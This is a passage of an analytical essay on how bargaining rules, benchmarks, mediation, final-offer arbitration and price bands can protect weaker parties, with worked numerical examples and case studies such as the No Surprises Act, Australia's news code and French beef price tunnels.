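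Diffractor proposes a fallback in which each side's action is its best response to the other's, and the two sides split the remaining gains equally. In the bicycle example, the buyer wouldn't pay the neighbour 5 once the talks had failed, so the seller's fallback would stay at 60 and the price at 80. Diffractor acknowledges that many games have several such fallbacks, with no obvious way to choose between them. A commenter adds that parties might change their preferences before bargaining to get a better fallback. For example, a buyer who came to enjoy retaliation could make the threat honestly.

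### Removing the reward for threats

The ROSE value, a later LessWrong proposal whose name stands for random-order surplus extraction, avoids the choice between fallbacks by letting each side move first in turn and averaging the results. In the bicycle sale it works as follows:

1. If the buyer moves first, he commits to a plan and pays the seller just enough to go along with it. She could get 60 elsewhere, so she gets 60 and he gains 40.
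2. If the seller moves first, she can hold out for 100, because the buyer has no better alternative.
3. The average price is 80.

Suppose the buyer could spread a rumour that would cost the seller 20 whether or not she sold to him. When he moves first, he could get her to agree for 40, but the rumour would also reduce the joint total from 100 to 80, so he would still gain only 40. The procedure then lets the seller keep the rest of the full 100, so the price stays at 80, whereas the coco value would lower it to 70.

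The original threat, to remove the neighbour's offer, still works. It harms the seller only if she refuses to sell, so the joint total from a sale stays at 100 while her alternative falls to 40. The ROSE price drops to 70, the same as under the coco value. The proposal acknowledges this weakness, and real threats are usually of this kind. ROSE does limit the threatening side's gain to what it could extract by moving first, so making an already effective threat crueller doesn't increase that gain.

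Like the coco value, ROSE reaches the highest total and gives each side at least what it could secure alone. It also requires known payoffs and enforceable payments. But resisting threats doesn't always help the weaker party. When only one side has a decision to make, ROSE gives that side only the most it could get without a deal, and the other side gets all the gain from the deal. A baker who would otherwise throw away a finished loaf would get almost nothing for it unless he had agreed a price before baking.

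### Who decides where each side starts

Payoffs alone don't determine what counts as a threat, as one of Kalai and Kalai's examples shows. Watering a lawn is worth 1 to the woman who can water it and 5 to the man next door. The coco value gives each of them 3, so he pays her 2. ROSE gives her 1 and him 5, with no payment. Kalai and Kalai find the equal split reasonable if the neighbours share the lawn, but they think it may be unfair for her to charge him if she owns it and he merely enjoys the view.

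In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, raises the same issue about AI agents that would negotiate over noise, pollution and other nuisances. Krier argues that even when bargaining costs little, it needs a default position, such as a right to make noise or a right to quiet. Suppose throwing a party is worth 30 to the host and quiet is worth 50 to the neighbour. There is no party under either right, but the neighbour pays the host between 30 and 50 to prevent it if the host has a right to make noise, and nothing if the neighbour has a right to quiet.

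Krier adds that the default can change which deal people reach. A poor farmer may sell pollution rights cheaply because he needs cash, and people often demand more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it. Krier therefore calls the default a "normative, collective choice". Agents can make it explicit and easier to renegotiate, but they can't work out the right default from the parties' preferences. Krier would start from existing law and use democratic politics to change it.

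Existing law is a practical starting point because neither party can rewrite it during a negotiation. But it may protect gains from earlier threats, and a party with enough political power can change it before bargaining begins. Krier acknowledges that powerful people can't credibly promise not to exploit their position later, and hopes that public records and automated audits will deter abuse. Mohseni advises agreeing on binding terms while the weaker side still has leverage, because those terms are themselves a bargain and will reflect the balance of power at the time.

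## Fair-deal benchmarks set by a third party

The two sides can have a third party work out a fair deal and compare the actual deal with it, instead of relying on the balance of power. The bicycle seller who got 63 received 17 less than the equal-split price of 80. Whether knowing this helps her depends on how the third party uses the benchmark. The third party can publish it, propose it to both sides, use it to choose between their final offers, or let the seller undo a deal that falls far below it.

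### What the third party has to know

Comparable prices require the least private information. Suppose five similar bicycles recently sold for 63, 70, 78, 82 and 85. The median is 78, and anyone with the sales records can calculate it without knowing either side's limit. But if skilled buyers had already pushed most sellers' prices down, so that the five prices were 63, 64, 66, 78 and 82, the median would be 66 and a sale at 63 would look almost fair.

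To split the surplus equally, the third party needs to know both sides' limits, and each side has a reason to misstate its own. If the seller will accept no less than 60 and the buyer will pay no more than 100, a price halfway between their limits is 80. The seller can raise it to 85 by claiming a limit of 70, and the buyer can lower it by understating his limit. If the seller claims 85 and the buyer claims 80, the third party will find no possible deal, although there is a surplus of 40.

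A third party applying the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky rule to a deal with several issues needs to know how each side values every package and how it feels about risk. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar, 2026) presents a model trained to estimate the Nash solution without a full list of possible outcomes. The model still needs each side's disagreement payoff, resource limits and priorities. Its recommendations reached 99% of the Nash optimum on synthetic problems but only 54% and 89% on two collections of human negotiations, so near-optimal results on synthetic problems may be a poor guide to how well such a model handles real ones.

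An arbitrator who doesn't know how much each party values a deal can sometimes find out from the parties, if they know each other's values. In Peitler's procedure, each party proposes a deal and states what fraction of their best possible gains it would give each side. If the proposals differ, the one whose fractions have the highest total goes forward, and each party in turn can accept the deal or take a payoff equal to the fraction stated for them. Suppose the buyer's proposal goes forward. It sets a price of 70 and claims this gives the seller half of her best possible gain of 40. It really gives her a quarter, so she rejects it and takes a payoff of 20 instead of 10, while the buyer gets nothing. This discourages exaggeration, but the procedure depends on the parties knowing each other's values, and a weaker party often doesn't know the other side's.

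### Publishing prices

The mildest way to use a benchmark is to disclose it to the weaker party. American car dealers negotiate the price of new cars, and before the internet few buyers knew the invoice price the dealer had paid. Zettelmeyer, Scott Morton and Silva-Risso (2005), in *How the Internet Lowers Prices*, matched survey answers with dealers' records for about 1,500 cars sold in California in 2002. Online information and a referral from an online buying service together lowered the price by 1.5%, which was 22% of the dealer's average gross margin. The invoice price seemed to be the most valuable information, because it helped buyers judge how low a dealer could go.

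Buyers who disliked bargaining paid 1.5% less if they had researched the car they bought, while those who enjoyed bargaining gained nothing from such research. A referral from a buying service saved both groups about 0.7%. The researchers suggest that this is because the service can send future customers to a different dealer, a threat that works however well the buyer haggles. Buyers chose whether to go online, so some of the effect may reflect differences between those who did and those who didn't, although the researchers adjusted for attitudes to bargaining, willingness to search and knowledge of cars.

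An earlier study by the same team, *Consumer Information and Discrimination* (Morton, Zettelmeyer and Silva-Risso, 2003), found a similar pattern across ethnic groups. African-American and Hispanic buyers who shopped offline paid about 2% more than other offline buyers. Differences in income, education, search costs and other observable traits explained 65% of that gap. Online, minority buyers paid nearly the same as white buyers.

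Professional buyers can also lack information. In *Transparency and Negotiated Prices*, Grennan and Swanson (2018) studied hospitals that joined a database showing what other hospitals paid for the same supplies. They compared price changes at hospitals that joined at different times, focusing on coronary stents, which cost $1,615 on average. The average effect of joining was small and statistically uncertain. Hospitals that had been paying high prices for a brand saved $27 per stent, and those that also bought it in large volumes saved $71, or about 4%. Across 52 product categories, high-price, high-volume buyers saved an average of 3.9% on items that doctors choose, such as stents and artificial hips, and 1.6% on commodities such as gloves.

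Bargaining theory offers an explanation for why only the highest prices fell. In the model that Grennan and Swanson use, the two sides take turns making offers, and each round of delay reduces the value of a deal to each side by some factor. If the hospital makes the first offer, the supplier's share of the surplus is

δ_S(1 − δ_B)/(1 − δ_Bδ_S),

where δ_B and δ_S are the fractions of value that the buyer and supplier keep after each round. If the hospital keeps 0.9, a patient supplier that keeps 0.95 gets 66% of the surplus, and an impatient one that keeps 0.8 gets 29%. A hospital that can't tell the two apart and fears the worst will offer every supplier 66%. Once the database reveals that a supplier has accepted less elsewhere, the hospital can offer less too. A hospital that was already paying the lower price learns nothing useful.

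Hospitals also saved less because they had to reopen contracts or wait for them to come up for renewal. The researchers caution that general transparency could have different effects from a subscription database. One danger is that sellers can read published prices too. The economists Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard found that concrete prices in Denmark rose by 15–20% within a year after the competition authority began publishing each concrete maker's prices in the 1990s, probably because firms could see who was undercutting whom. Publishing a median or a range instead of each firm's price reduces that risk.

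### A proposal that each side answers in private

A mediator can also propose a specific price to both sides, which is called a mediator's proposal. Each side tells the mediator in confidence whether it accepts. If both accept, they have a deal. If either refuses, the mediator reports only that there is no deal, so a side that refused never learns whether the other accepted. If the seller accepts a price of 80 and the buyer refuses, the buyer won't know to treat 80 as her new asking price.

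This also means that neither side gains by misstating its limit, provided that the proposal is final and the mediator chooses the price without relying on what the parties say about themselves. Kathleen Hagerty and William Rogerson showed in 1987 that, under fairly general conditions, posting a price in this way is essentially the only voluntary, unsubsidised scheme in which honesty is always best for each side.

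A fixed proposal keeps both sides honest but misses some worthwhile deals. Suppose each side's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. A worthwhile deal exists half the time, but a proposal of 50 succeeds only when the seller's limit is below 50 and the buyer's is above it, which happens a quarter of the time. The missed deals tend to be less valuable, so the proposal still secures 75% of the possible gains. The best voluntary scheme without a subsidy would secure about 84%.

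A proposal helps the weaker party less if refusing it merely restarts the haggling. A buyer who is sure he can get the bicycle for 63 will refuse a proposal of 80. He will accept it only if he thinks the talks might well fail. How far the mediator can move the price therefore depends on the risk of breakdown, as does the range under a no-protocol floor.

Bargainers may also stop making concessions while they wait for the mediator. If the seller is asking 95, the buyer is offering 65 and they expect the mediator to propose the midpoint, each 10 that the seller concedes will lower the proposal by 5. Proposing the midpoint also rewards a skilled buyer for starting low. A mediator can remove both incentives by basing the proposal on comparable sales and ignoring the parties' offers, though the parties may still decide that haggling is a waste of time.

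### Choosing between two final offers

An arbitrator can impose a price on a side that would refuse a proposal. If arbitrators tended to split the difference, both sides would have reason to make extreme claims. The American Arbitration Association denies that its arbitrators do this and, as Peitler notes, reports that they decide clearly in favour of one party in over 94.5% of cases. In final-offer arbitration, also called baseball arbitration because American baseball uses it for salaries, each side submits one figure. The arbitrator has to choose one of the two, so cannot split the difference.

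The economist Henry Farber modelled the incentives in 1980. The arbitrator has a fair price in mind and picks the closer offer, but the parties don't know exactly what that price is. If the seller asks for *s* and the buyer offers *b*, the seller wins when the arbitrator's fair price is above the midpoint, *m* = (*s* + *b*)/2. Her expected price is

*s*(1 − *F*(*m*)) + *bF*(*m*),

where *F*(*m*) is the probability that the arbitrator's price is below *m*. A higher *s* increases what she gets if she wins but makes winning less likely.

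Suppose both sides think the arbitrator's price follows a bell curve centred on 80 with a standard deviation of 4. If neither side is risk-averse, the seller's best offer is about 85 and the buyer's is about 75, which gives an expected price of 80. Doubling the standard deviation moves the offers to about 90 and 70. A buyer who bargains more aggressively and offers 63 against 85 has only a 7% chance of winning and pays 83.5 on average, which is 3.5 more than if he had offered 75.

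The weaker party still has to choose its own offer well. A seller who asks for 100 when the buyer offers 75 will win only 3% of the time and get about 76 on average. A timid seller who asks for 77 will win 84% of the time but still average only about 77. The size of the awards is therefore a better measure of how well the process treats a side than the share of cases it wins.

### Medical bills in the United States

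The No Surprises Act has tested this kind of arbitration on a very large scale. Since 2022, the law has limited what insured patients pay when, for example, an emergency doctor is outside their insurer's network. The doctor or hospital and the insurer then bargain over the rest of the bill. If they can't agree, either can ask an arbitrator to choose between their offers. Among other factors, the arbitrator must consider the qualifying payment amount, which is generally the insurer's median in-network rate for the service in 2019, adjusted for inflation.

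The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency, reports in its *Supplemental Background on Federal Independent Dispute Resolution Public Use Files* that arbitrators decided 1,145,039 disputes in the second half of 2025. Providers won about 85% of them and insurers about 14%. The winning offer was above the median in-network rate in about 87% of decisions.

Awards have often been several times that rate. A Georgetown University study, reported in TechTarget's *$15.6B provider payouts fuel surge in No Surprises Act costs*, found that providers who won received a median of 445% of it. For emergency services, the median winning offer was 2.5 to 3 times the in-network rate in 2023 and 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. The highest multiples were for neurology and neuromuscular procedures, for which Becker's Spine Review's *24x insurer’s rate* gives medians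 of 2,394% and 2,585% in the last two quarters of 2025. CMS notes that multiples tend to be higher for cheap services, where a small difference in dollars is a large percentage.

Providers attribute part of their success to insurers' conduct. Three medical societies calculated that insurers lost about a quarter of disputed items in 2025 by default, because they didn't take part or missed deadlines. TechTarget's *New analysis points finger at payers for IDR problems* adds that, excluding defaults, insurers offered no more than the median in-network rate for nearly 40% of items. For 8.2% of items, they offered $1 or less.

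Low offers would explain many of insurers' losses if arbitrators think that fair payment is well above the in-network rate. Suppose the arbitrator has 300% of that rate in mind and the provider asks for 400%. An insurer that offers 100% loses and pays 400%, while one that offers 250% wins. Defaults explain much less, since CMS found that providers won 84% of the disputes that both sides contested in late 2025, almost the same as their overall win rate.

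An arbitration process meant to even out bargaining power can give a new advantage to whoever uses it most. Ten parties or their representatives started about 66% of disputes in the second half of 2025, and three of them (HaloMD, Team Health and SCP Health) started about 38%. These three represent thousands of clinicians, so they have far more experience of arbitration than a single practice could acquire. The law has therefore not simply transferred money from strong insurers to small practices.

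Patients were the weakest party, and the No Surprises Act protects them by taking them out of the dispute. Hoadley and Watts, in *Spending On IDR Process Pushes No Surprises Act Costs*, find that the law has protected patients from surprise bills but severely undermined its other goal of lower premiums. They put the cost of the arbitration system at more than $22.4 billion over four years. The Employee Benefit Research Institute estimates that disputes closed in 2025 added $8.39 billion to what employers' health plans owed, or about 63 cents per $100 of their costs (Atta 2026, *No Surprises Act Arbitration Added $8.39B in 2025 Plan Obligations*). The effect on premiums is still unclear, but patients could end up paying for part of the awards.

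The system has also made negotiation less attractive. The law requires 30 business days of open negotiation before arbitration, but a provider that expects to win 85% of the time at several times the in-network rate has little reason to settle for less. The government expected about 22,000 disputes a year, but the Georgetown researchers counted 2.6 million in 2025. Since June 2026, a new rule has cut the administrative fee from $115 to $15 per party, according to National Law Review's *No Surprises Here! Government Issues Final Rule in NSA*. It is also meant to make the negotiation period more useful, but the lower fee makes it cheaper to skip serious negotiation.

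### Who calculates the benchmark

Insurers calculate the median in-network rate themselves, although they benefit when it is low. Providers have objected in particular to "ghost rates", which are contract prices for services that a provider doesn't perform and so has no reason to negotiate. Suppose three doctors who perform a procedure have contract rates of 100, 110 and 120, and two who never perform it have contract rates of 40. Including the ghost rates lowers the median from 110 to 100.

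In August 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that regulators had been wrong to tell insurers to include ghost rates and leave out bonus payments when calculating their median in-network rates. Mondaq's *No Surprises Act* notes that the court allowed insurers to exclude agreements covering a single case. The American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) argues that the ruling undermines studies that express awards as multiples of the in-network median, which its *Flawed Health Affairs Analysis of Surprise Billing Process* (2026) calls an unreliable benchmark. ACEP has a point about the exact multiples, but a typical winning award is 445% of the median, so a corrected calculation would have to raise the median more than fourfold to match it.

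Whoever calculates a benchmark should have no stake in it, and both sides should be able to check the data. An independent body could still come to favour one side, for instance if it depends on large companies for its data or fees. This bias would be easier to detect if the body published its method and let outsiders recalculate the figure from anonymised records.

### When one award raises the next

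A benchmark based on recent deals can drift if awards become part of it. Suppose each award is 10% above the current benchmark. If the latest award replaces the benchmark every time, the benchmark will be 2.6 times as high after ten rounds. If each award has a weight of one quarter in the new benchmark, the benchmark will still rise by 28% over the same ten rounds.

Congress avoided the most direct form of this problem by tying the median in-network rate to 2019 contracts. But arbitrators also consider other evidence, and CMS reports that providers often base their offers on what the same insurer previously paid for out-of-network care. An award can therefore support a higher claim in the next case. The median winning offer for surgery rose from about 3 times the in-network rate in early 2023 to over 9 times a year later and around 13 times by the end of 2024, according to the Congressional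 Research Service's *No Surprises Act (NSA) Independent Dispute Resolution (IDR) Process Data Analysis* (2025).

These figures don't prove that earlier awards raised later ones, because providers may also have learned which cases were worth bringing. According to Healthcare Dive, the Georgetown researchers have a simpler concern, which is that past results encourage providers to bring more cases and demand more. Freezing the benchmark, as Congress did, prevents drift but makes it less accurate as costs change. A marketplace could instead keep updating the benchmark but exclude arbitrated prices and deals made under the threat of arbitration. This would require enough ordinary deals, and arbitration tends to reduce their number.

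### Arbitration as a threat in Australia

Australia's News Media Bargaining Code, which became law in 2021, was meant to help news publishers bargain with Google and Facebook's owner, Meta. A platform designated by the government must negotiate with registered publishers over payment for news. If they can't agree, a panel chooses between their final offers. The panel considers how much each side benefits from the news appearing on the platform, what the news costs to produce and whether the payment would unduly burden the platform. It must also consider the imbalance in bargaining power, so it isn't supposed to treat the price the platform could have imposed as fair.

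The threat of designation was enough to produce deals. The Australian Treasury's 2022 review counted more than 30 agreements, and Rod Sims, former head of the competition regulator, estimated they were worth over A$200 million a year. The terms were confidential, so a small publisher had no public benchmark to compare its offer with.

A platform can avoid paying under the code by no longer carrying news, a weakness that American medical arbitration lacks. Meta briefly blocked news in Australia before the law passed, and it has blocked news in Canada since 2023 in response to a similar law. In March 2024 it said it would not renew its Australian deals. In December 2024 the government, which had still not designated any platform, announced a News Bargaining Incentive to supplement the code. Large platforms would pay a charge whether or not they carried news, and could reduce it by making deals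 with publishers. A platform would therefore still have to pay if it refused to make deals.

### Undoing a deal at less than half the value

A court can also leave the parties to bargain freely and step in only when the result is very far from the benchmark. Roman law had such a rule for land sales, and later lawyers called it *laesio enormis*, or "enormous loss". The emperor Justinian's sixth-century code attributes it to Diocletian, who ruled two centuries earlier. A seller who received less than half the fair price could get the land back by returning the money, unless the buyer chose to pay the difference. Medieval lawyers extended the rule to buyers and to other kinds of contract.

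Austria's civil code still has a general rule that a party receiving less than half of the ordinary market value of what it gave can ask a court to cancel the contract. The other side can save the contract by making up the full difference. The court uses the values at the time of the agreement, and the injured party normally has three years to sue. The injured party doesn't have to prove fraud, pressure or bad faith. The right doesn't apply to someone who knew the true value and agreed anyway, or who said they were paying extra because the item was special to them. Only businesses can waive the right in advance.

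Suppose someone sells an inherited painting worth 1,000 for 300. She can demand it back unless the buyer pays another 700. If he had paid 500, she would have no claim, so the rule gives a knowledgeable buyer a reason to offer just over half. But a buyer who pays 500 gains 500 for certain, while one who pays 300 gains 700 if the seller doesn't sue and nothing if she does. He therefore does better by offering 500 only if more than two in seven sellers would sue.

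Because the threshold is one half, the rule protects against very large losses but not ordinary ones. If the bicycle's market value is 80, the seller can cancel only if the price is below 40, and the buyer only if it is above 160. Both prices are beyond the limits that the parties set for themselves. Haiku's sale of the broken folding bike in Project Deal for $38 could not be cancelled, even if the bike's market value was the $65 that Opus sold it for. A threshold closer to market value would cover more such cases, but it would also make more contracts uncertain and require courts to value goods more precisely. Price bands, in which a third party forbids prices outside a narrower range in advance, are a separate question.

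Private values cause less trouble here because the court uses the market value, but market value can miss what matters to the parties. A family photograph has almost no market value, but its owner may reasonably refuse 1,000 for it. The rule also relies on the weaker party to discover the loss and go to court, and people who don't notice a bad deal will rarely do either. A marketplace with good price records could notify users when a deal crosses the threshold, so they at least know they have a claim.

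### AI systems as mediators and arbitrators

AI could make mediation and arbitration cheap enough for small deals. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) simulated a market in which 18 agents, all running on the model DeepSeek-V3, made and bartered three goods over 200 rounds. Each agent needed the two goods it couldn't make, and could cheat by taking a partner's goods and delivering nothing. The researchers added up to 16 hostile agents that always cheated, and compared eight sets of rules.

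Mediation gave honest agents the highest total payoff, 1,556, against 1,209 when they could only communicate. At the start, the agents proposed and voted on instructions for a neutral mediator. Either side could then delegate a trade to it, and if both did, neither could cheat. A complaints system, in which victims paid a fee to bring a case, came second to last with 852. Agents rarely used it, which suggests that AI agents, too, may get little help from a remedy that the injured side has to start and pay for.

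When this mediator ordered a "fair" trade, the trade went through on the proposer's original terms, however lopsided they were. The mediator could also split the difference between unequal quantities or cancel the trade. Payoffs were more unequal under mediation (a Gini coefficient of 0.221, where 0 means perfect equality) than under a system of automatic warnings and fines (0.068). The experiment supports guaranteed delivery as a protection against cheating but doesn't test protection against a bad price.

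The researchers also ran each set of rules only once. When they replaced the simple cheats with AI attackers, the most damaging version reduced honest agents' payoff under mediation by 13.3%, but an earlier version raised it by 14.0%. Ng and Shen suggest that this failed attack gave honest agents more chances to trade. Chance could also have produced differences of that size, so repeated runs are needed before anyone relies on mediation's 29% advantage.

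A mediator that did look for fair deals could work with AI delegates. Each person would tell their own delegate what they want, and the delegates would pass sensitive details to the mediator, a system that neither side controls. It would send proposed deals back for approval, along with any questions the delegates couldn't settle. It could consider far more combinations than a human mediator, such as adding the child seat to the bicycle sale. Secure computing could stop it from revealing one side's limit to the other. But confidentiality doesn't make people honest, because a seller can still raise the proposed price by overstating her limit.

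Automated arbitration would start from a clause in the contract. If a dispute arose, each side would submit evidence to an AI arbitrator through a private channel, and the arbitrator could request more. Its decision could release money from escrow without anyone having to sue. Either side could appeal to a human, and auditors could check a random sample of decisions. This would help with losses of a few dollars, which are far too small to take to court. But the American experience with medical bills suggests that as arbitration gets cheaper, parties may choose it over a settlement more often.

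AI arbitrators could be more predictable than human ones, which in Farber's model would bring final offers closer together. If the standard deviation of the arbitrator's fair price fell from 4 to 1, the gap between the best offers would shrink from about 10 to 2.5, and a weaker party would have less to lose from a poor guess. But a party with access to the same AI model could rehearse its case thousands of times and submit the version that wins most often, so the side with more computing power would regain some of its advantage.

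Bias would also spread further than it does with human arbitrators, whose errors differ. If most marketplaces used the same underlying model and it slightly favoured sellers, or whichever side wrote more fluently, all their decisions would be biased in the same direction. Their awards would enter the price records, and a new benchmark based on those records would repeat the bias. A marketplace could test for this by swapping the parties' names and roles in old cases and checking whether the decision changes. Using models from several developers would help only if their errors differ, and models trained on similar records of human bargaining may well make the same errors.

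## Price bands and fixed prices

A price band limits the prices the two sides can agree on, whereas benchmarks and arbitrators correct a price after the haggling is over. Someone sets a lower limit *L* and an upper limit *U*, perhaps from a record of comparable sales, and no sale can take place at a price outside them.

### How a band changes a bargain

In the simplest design, the two sides bargain as usual, and the protocol moves their price to the nearest limit if it falls outside the band. With limits of 75 and 85, a haggled price of 63 for the bicycle becomes 75, a price of 92 becomes 85, and a price of 78 stays the same.

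A sale is possible only if the band overlaps the range of prices that both sides accept. For the bicycle, that range is 60 to 100, so the sale goes ahead. If the buyer would pay no more than 70, there would be no sale, even though the bicycle is worth 10 more to him than to the seller. When the band and the range overlap, moving the price never takes either side past its limit.

People who know about the band may also bargain differently. Suppose equally skilled parties would agree on 80 and a regulator introduces a floor of 75 with no ceiling. Under the Nash solution the price stays at 80, because the floor removes only prices they wouldn't have chosen. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule it rises to about 84.60. The floor cuts the buyer's best possible gain from 40 to 25 but leaves the seller's at 40, so giving each side the same fraction of its best possible gain now requires (*p* − 60)/40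 = (100 − *p*)/25. A floor can therefore raise prices that were already above it, depending on how people bargain.

### What a floor costs

Suppose a seller has a digital file that costs nothing to copy, and a buyer's value for it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The buyer bargains so well that he always gets the lowest price the rules allow. Without a price floor, he pays almost nothing, every sale goes ahead, and the average surplus is 50, nearly all of which goes to him.

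A floor at *L* stops the *L*% of sales in which the buyer's value is below *L*. Those sales would have been worth *L*/2 on average, so the average loss is (*L*/100) × (*L*/2), or *L*²/200.

| Floor | Sales stopped | Surplus lost | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.5 (1%) | 9 | 40.5 |
| 30 | 30% | 4.5 (9%) | 21 | 24.5 |
| 50 | 50% | 12.5 (25%) | 25 | 12.5 |
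| 70 | 70% | 24.5 (49%) | 21 | 4.5 |

A low floor destroys little surplus because the sales it prevents would have been worth little. The loss grows with the square of the floor, and once the floor is above 50, raising it further also hurts the seller. She gets 21 with a floor of either 30 or 70, but the floor of 70 destroys more than five times as much surplus.

These figures assume that the strong side knows the weak side's limit, so haggling without a floor loses no sales. If the strong side doesn't know the limit, a floor can increase sales. Suppose the bicycle is worth 100 to the buyer, the seller's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the buyer makes one final offer. He does best by offering 50, which half of sellers refuse. A floor of 70 forces him to offer 70, which 70% of sellers accept. The average surplus rises from 37.5 to 45.5, and the seller's part of it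 from 12.5 to 24.5. Economists make a similar argument for minimum wages where employers have the power to hold pay down.

### The minimum wage as a limit on bargaining

Flinn (2003), in *Minimum Wage Effects on Labor Market Outcomes under Search with Bargaining*, treats the minimum wage as a constraint on the Nash solution. In the model, people looking for work meet employers at random, and both sides see at once how much the worker would produce. If the job would produce θ an hour and continuing to search is worth *r* an hour to the worker, the wage is

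*w* = αθ + (1 − α)*r*,

where α is the worker's bargaining power. Without a minimum wage, the two sides agree whenever θ is at least *r*.

Suppose *r* is 4 and α is 0.25, so a job that produces 12 pays 6. If a minimum wage of 7 leaves *r* unchanged, it has three effects:

- Jobs that produce less than 7 disappear, including one that produces 6 and would have paid 4.50.
- Jobs that produce between 7 and 16 pay exactly 7.
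- Jobs that produce more than 16 pay the same as before.

The minimum wage therefore helps the second group at its employers' expense, and the jobs lost are those in the least productive matches. Nanos (2023), in *Minimum wage spillover effects and social welfare in a model of stochastic job matching*, notes that pairs who settle at the minimum no longer divide the surplus according to the Nash solution, and that they produce a spike in the distribution of wages. Flinn's data on Americans aged 16 to 24 contain such a spike. In September 1996, 5.9% of those with jobs earned exactly the federal minimum of $4.25. In October, after the minimum rose to $4.75, 7.0% earned exactly the new minimum.

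A minimum wage can also change *r*. Searching is worth more if workers expect better pay, and less if jobs are harder to find. If *r* rises to 4.40, a job that produces 20 pays 8.30 instead of 8, although both wages are well above the minimum. Nanos proves that these spillovers raise wages that are already above the minimum if and only if the minimum wage improves social welfare. In that model, a regulator could judge a floor by the prices just above it.

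Flinn found limited evidence that the 1996 minimum wage increase made workers and job seekers slightly better off. Doubling the minimum wage would have helped them more by the same measure, but with a "perhaps unacceptably high" unemployment rate. The estimate for doubling is less reliable because, as Flinn warns, such a large change could alter bargaining power itself.

In the 2003 model, any increase in a binding minimum wage reduces employment. *Minimum Wage Effects on Labor Market Outcomes under Search, Matching, and Endogenous Contact Rates* (Flinn, 2006) also lets the rate at which workers and employers meet respond to the wage. Unemployment then may or may not rise, and both sides can gain. For example, better pay might lead more people to look for work, which would help employers fill vacancies faster.

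Later models have different implications for minimum wages. *On-the-Job Search, Minimum Wages, and Labor Market Outcomes in an Equilibrium Bargaining Framework* adds workers who look for better jobs while employed, and finds that the efficient minimum wage is high even though people earn the minimum for only a small part of their careers. In *Firm Choices of Wage-Setting Protocols in the Presence of Minimum Wages*, firms choose how they set wages, so a minimum wage can change how many firms use each method. A minimum wage designed for one kind of bargaining may therefore end up applying to another.

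The evidence on jobs is more reassuring than the simple *L*²/200 calculation. In a 2019 study of 138 increases in US state minimum wages, Doruk Cengiz, Arindrajit Dube and two colleagues found that the number of low-wage jobs barely changed over the following five years. Other economists have found job losses, and none of this research shows what would happen with a floor far above the usual range.

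### Price bands for French farmers

France has tried price bands in farming, where small producers sell to much larger buyers. A law of October 2021, known as EGalim 2, lets a farmer and the first buyer put a *tunnel de prix* (price tunnel) in their written contract. The price can follow a formula based on costs and market prices, but it must stay within the band. A decree then set up a trial of compulsory bands for beef, from January 2022 to the end of 2026.

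The two sides could choose the limits freely, which undermined the protection. According to a 2025 report to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, beef farmers didn't necessarily get the protection they had expected, because negotiating the lower limit raises the same difficulties as negotiating the price. A buyer who can talk a farmer down to €5 a kilo can probably also get a band from €4.80 to €5.50. The report adds that bands still prevent the wild swings that some price formulas could produce. This helps both sides but doesn't correct an imbalance between them.

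Many farmers also sold without a contract, so no band applied. In *Application du mécanisme dit de « tunnel de prix » dans la filière bovins viande*, a parliamentary question to the agriculture minister, Brulebois (2026) cites the national audit office's finding that contracts covered about 12% of transactions. The consumer group UFC-Que Choisir (2025) estimates that about a quarter of beef was under contract in 2023. It also found that the price indices in farm contracts were often too low, followed real costs poorly or didn't exist. The Sénat, the upper house, also concluded in a review that buyers and sellers don't fully apply the EGalim laws and sometimes get around them.

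The 2021 decree called for an evaluation of the beef trial, but nobody carried one out, according to an amendment tabled in the Assemblée nationale. It is therefore unclear whether the bands raised farmers' incomes or led buyers to purchase less.

Beef prices fell sharply in 2026. By August, the price of young bulls from beef herds had fallen by more than €1 per kilo of carcass weight since the end of 2025, and farmers had protested outside dozens of slaughterhouses. A new farm law changes how contracts set the lower limit of a price band. The president signed it on 18 August, according to the Ministère de l'Agriculture's *La loi d'urgence pour la protection et la souveraineté agricoles* (2026). Under the text adopted by the Sénat, this limit can't be below the reference indicator for production costs, unless the parties state in an annex that they chose another indicator and explain why.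 Decrees can make price bands compulsory for particular products on a trial basis for five years, renewable once, with fines for contracts that leave them out. The trials must end by 1 January 2037.

The exception exists because EU rules require farmers and buyers to negotiate contract terms freely. The government's impact study for the Assemblée nationale therefore concludes that France can make them justify a lower floor but can't forbid one. A buyer with enough power over a farmer might supply the justification along with the contract, but the rule does make a low floor visible and gives inspectors a document to check.

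The beef trial ends on 31 December 2026, and a new compulsory band needs a decree. In August Brulebois asked when the decrees would appear and how the government would get more farmers to use contracts. A floor based on costs matters most when market prices fall below costs, but that is also when buyers have the strongest reason to look for suppliers who aren't bound by it.

### What a marketplace can do with a band

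A marketplace can also use a price band when it knows what each buyer would pay. Munagala, Shen and Xu (2024), in *The Limits of Interval-Regulated Price Discrimination*, study a seller with unlimited copies of a product and an intermediary, such as an advertising exchange, that has this information. The intermediary sorts buyers into groups, and the seller then chooses one price for each group. A regulator wants every price to fall within a band.

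In one of their examples, 30% of buyers value the product at 1, 20% at 4, 20% at 5 and 30% at 10. The seller's best single price is 10, which brings in 3 per buyer on average and leaves buyers with no gain. If the only permitted prices are 4 and 5, the intermediary can split the buyers into two groups. The first group contains everyone who values the product at 4, half of those who value it at 5 and two thirds of those who value it at 10, and there a price of 4 earns the seller as much as a price of 10. The second group contains the remaining buyers at 5 and 10, and there a price of 5 earns as much as a price of 10. Buyers who value the product at 1 can go in either group. The seller can therefore stay within the band and still earn 3 per buyer, while buyers gain 1.8 on average.

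Munagala and colleagues prove that whenever the intermediary can sort buyers so that the seller is willing to stay within the band, it can do so without raising the seller's revenue above the single-price level, and buyers get the rest of the available surplus. People who value the product below the bottom of the band still can't buy it. In the example, they make up 30% of the market but account for only 0.3 of a possible surplus of 5.1.

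If the marketplace can impose prices directly, buyers can do slightly better. The most the seller can earn from a single price within the band is 2.8, so buyers can gain 2.0.

These results show what an intermediary could do for buyers, but the same information lets it sort buyers in the seller's favour. A marketplace that earns its fees from sellers may well prefer that. The intermediary also has to know the most each buyer would pay, which a weaker party has good reason to keep secret.

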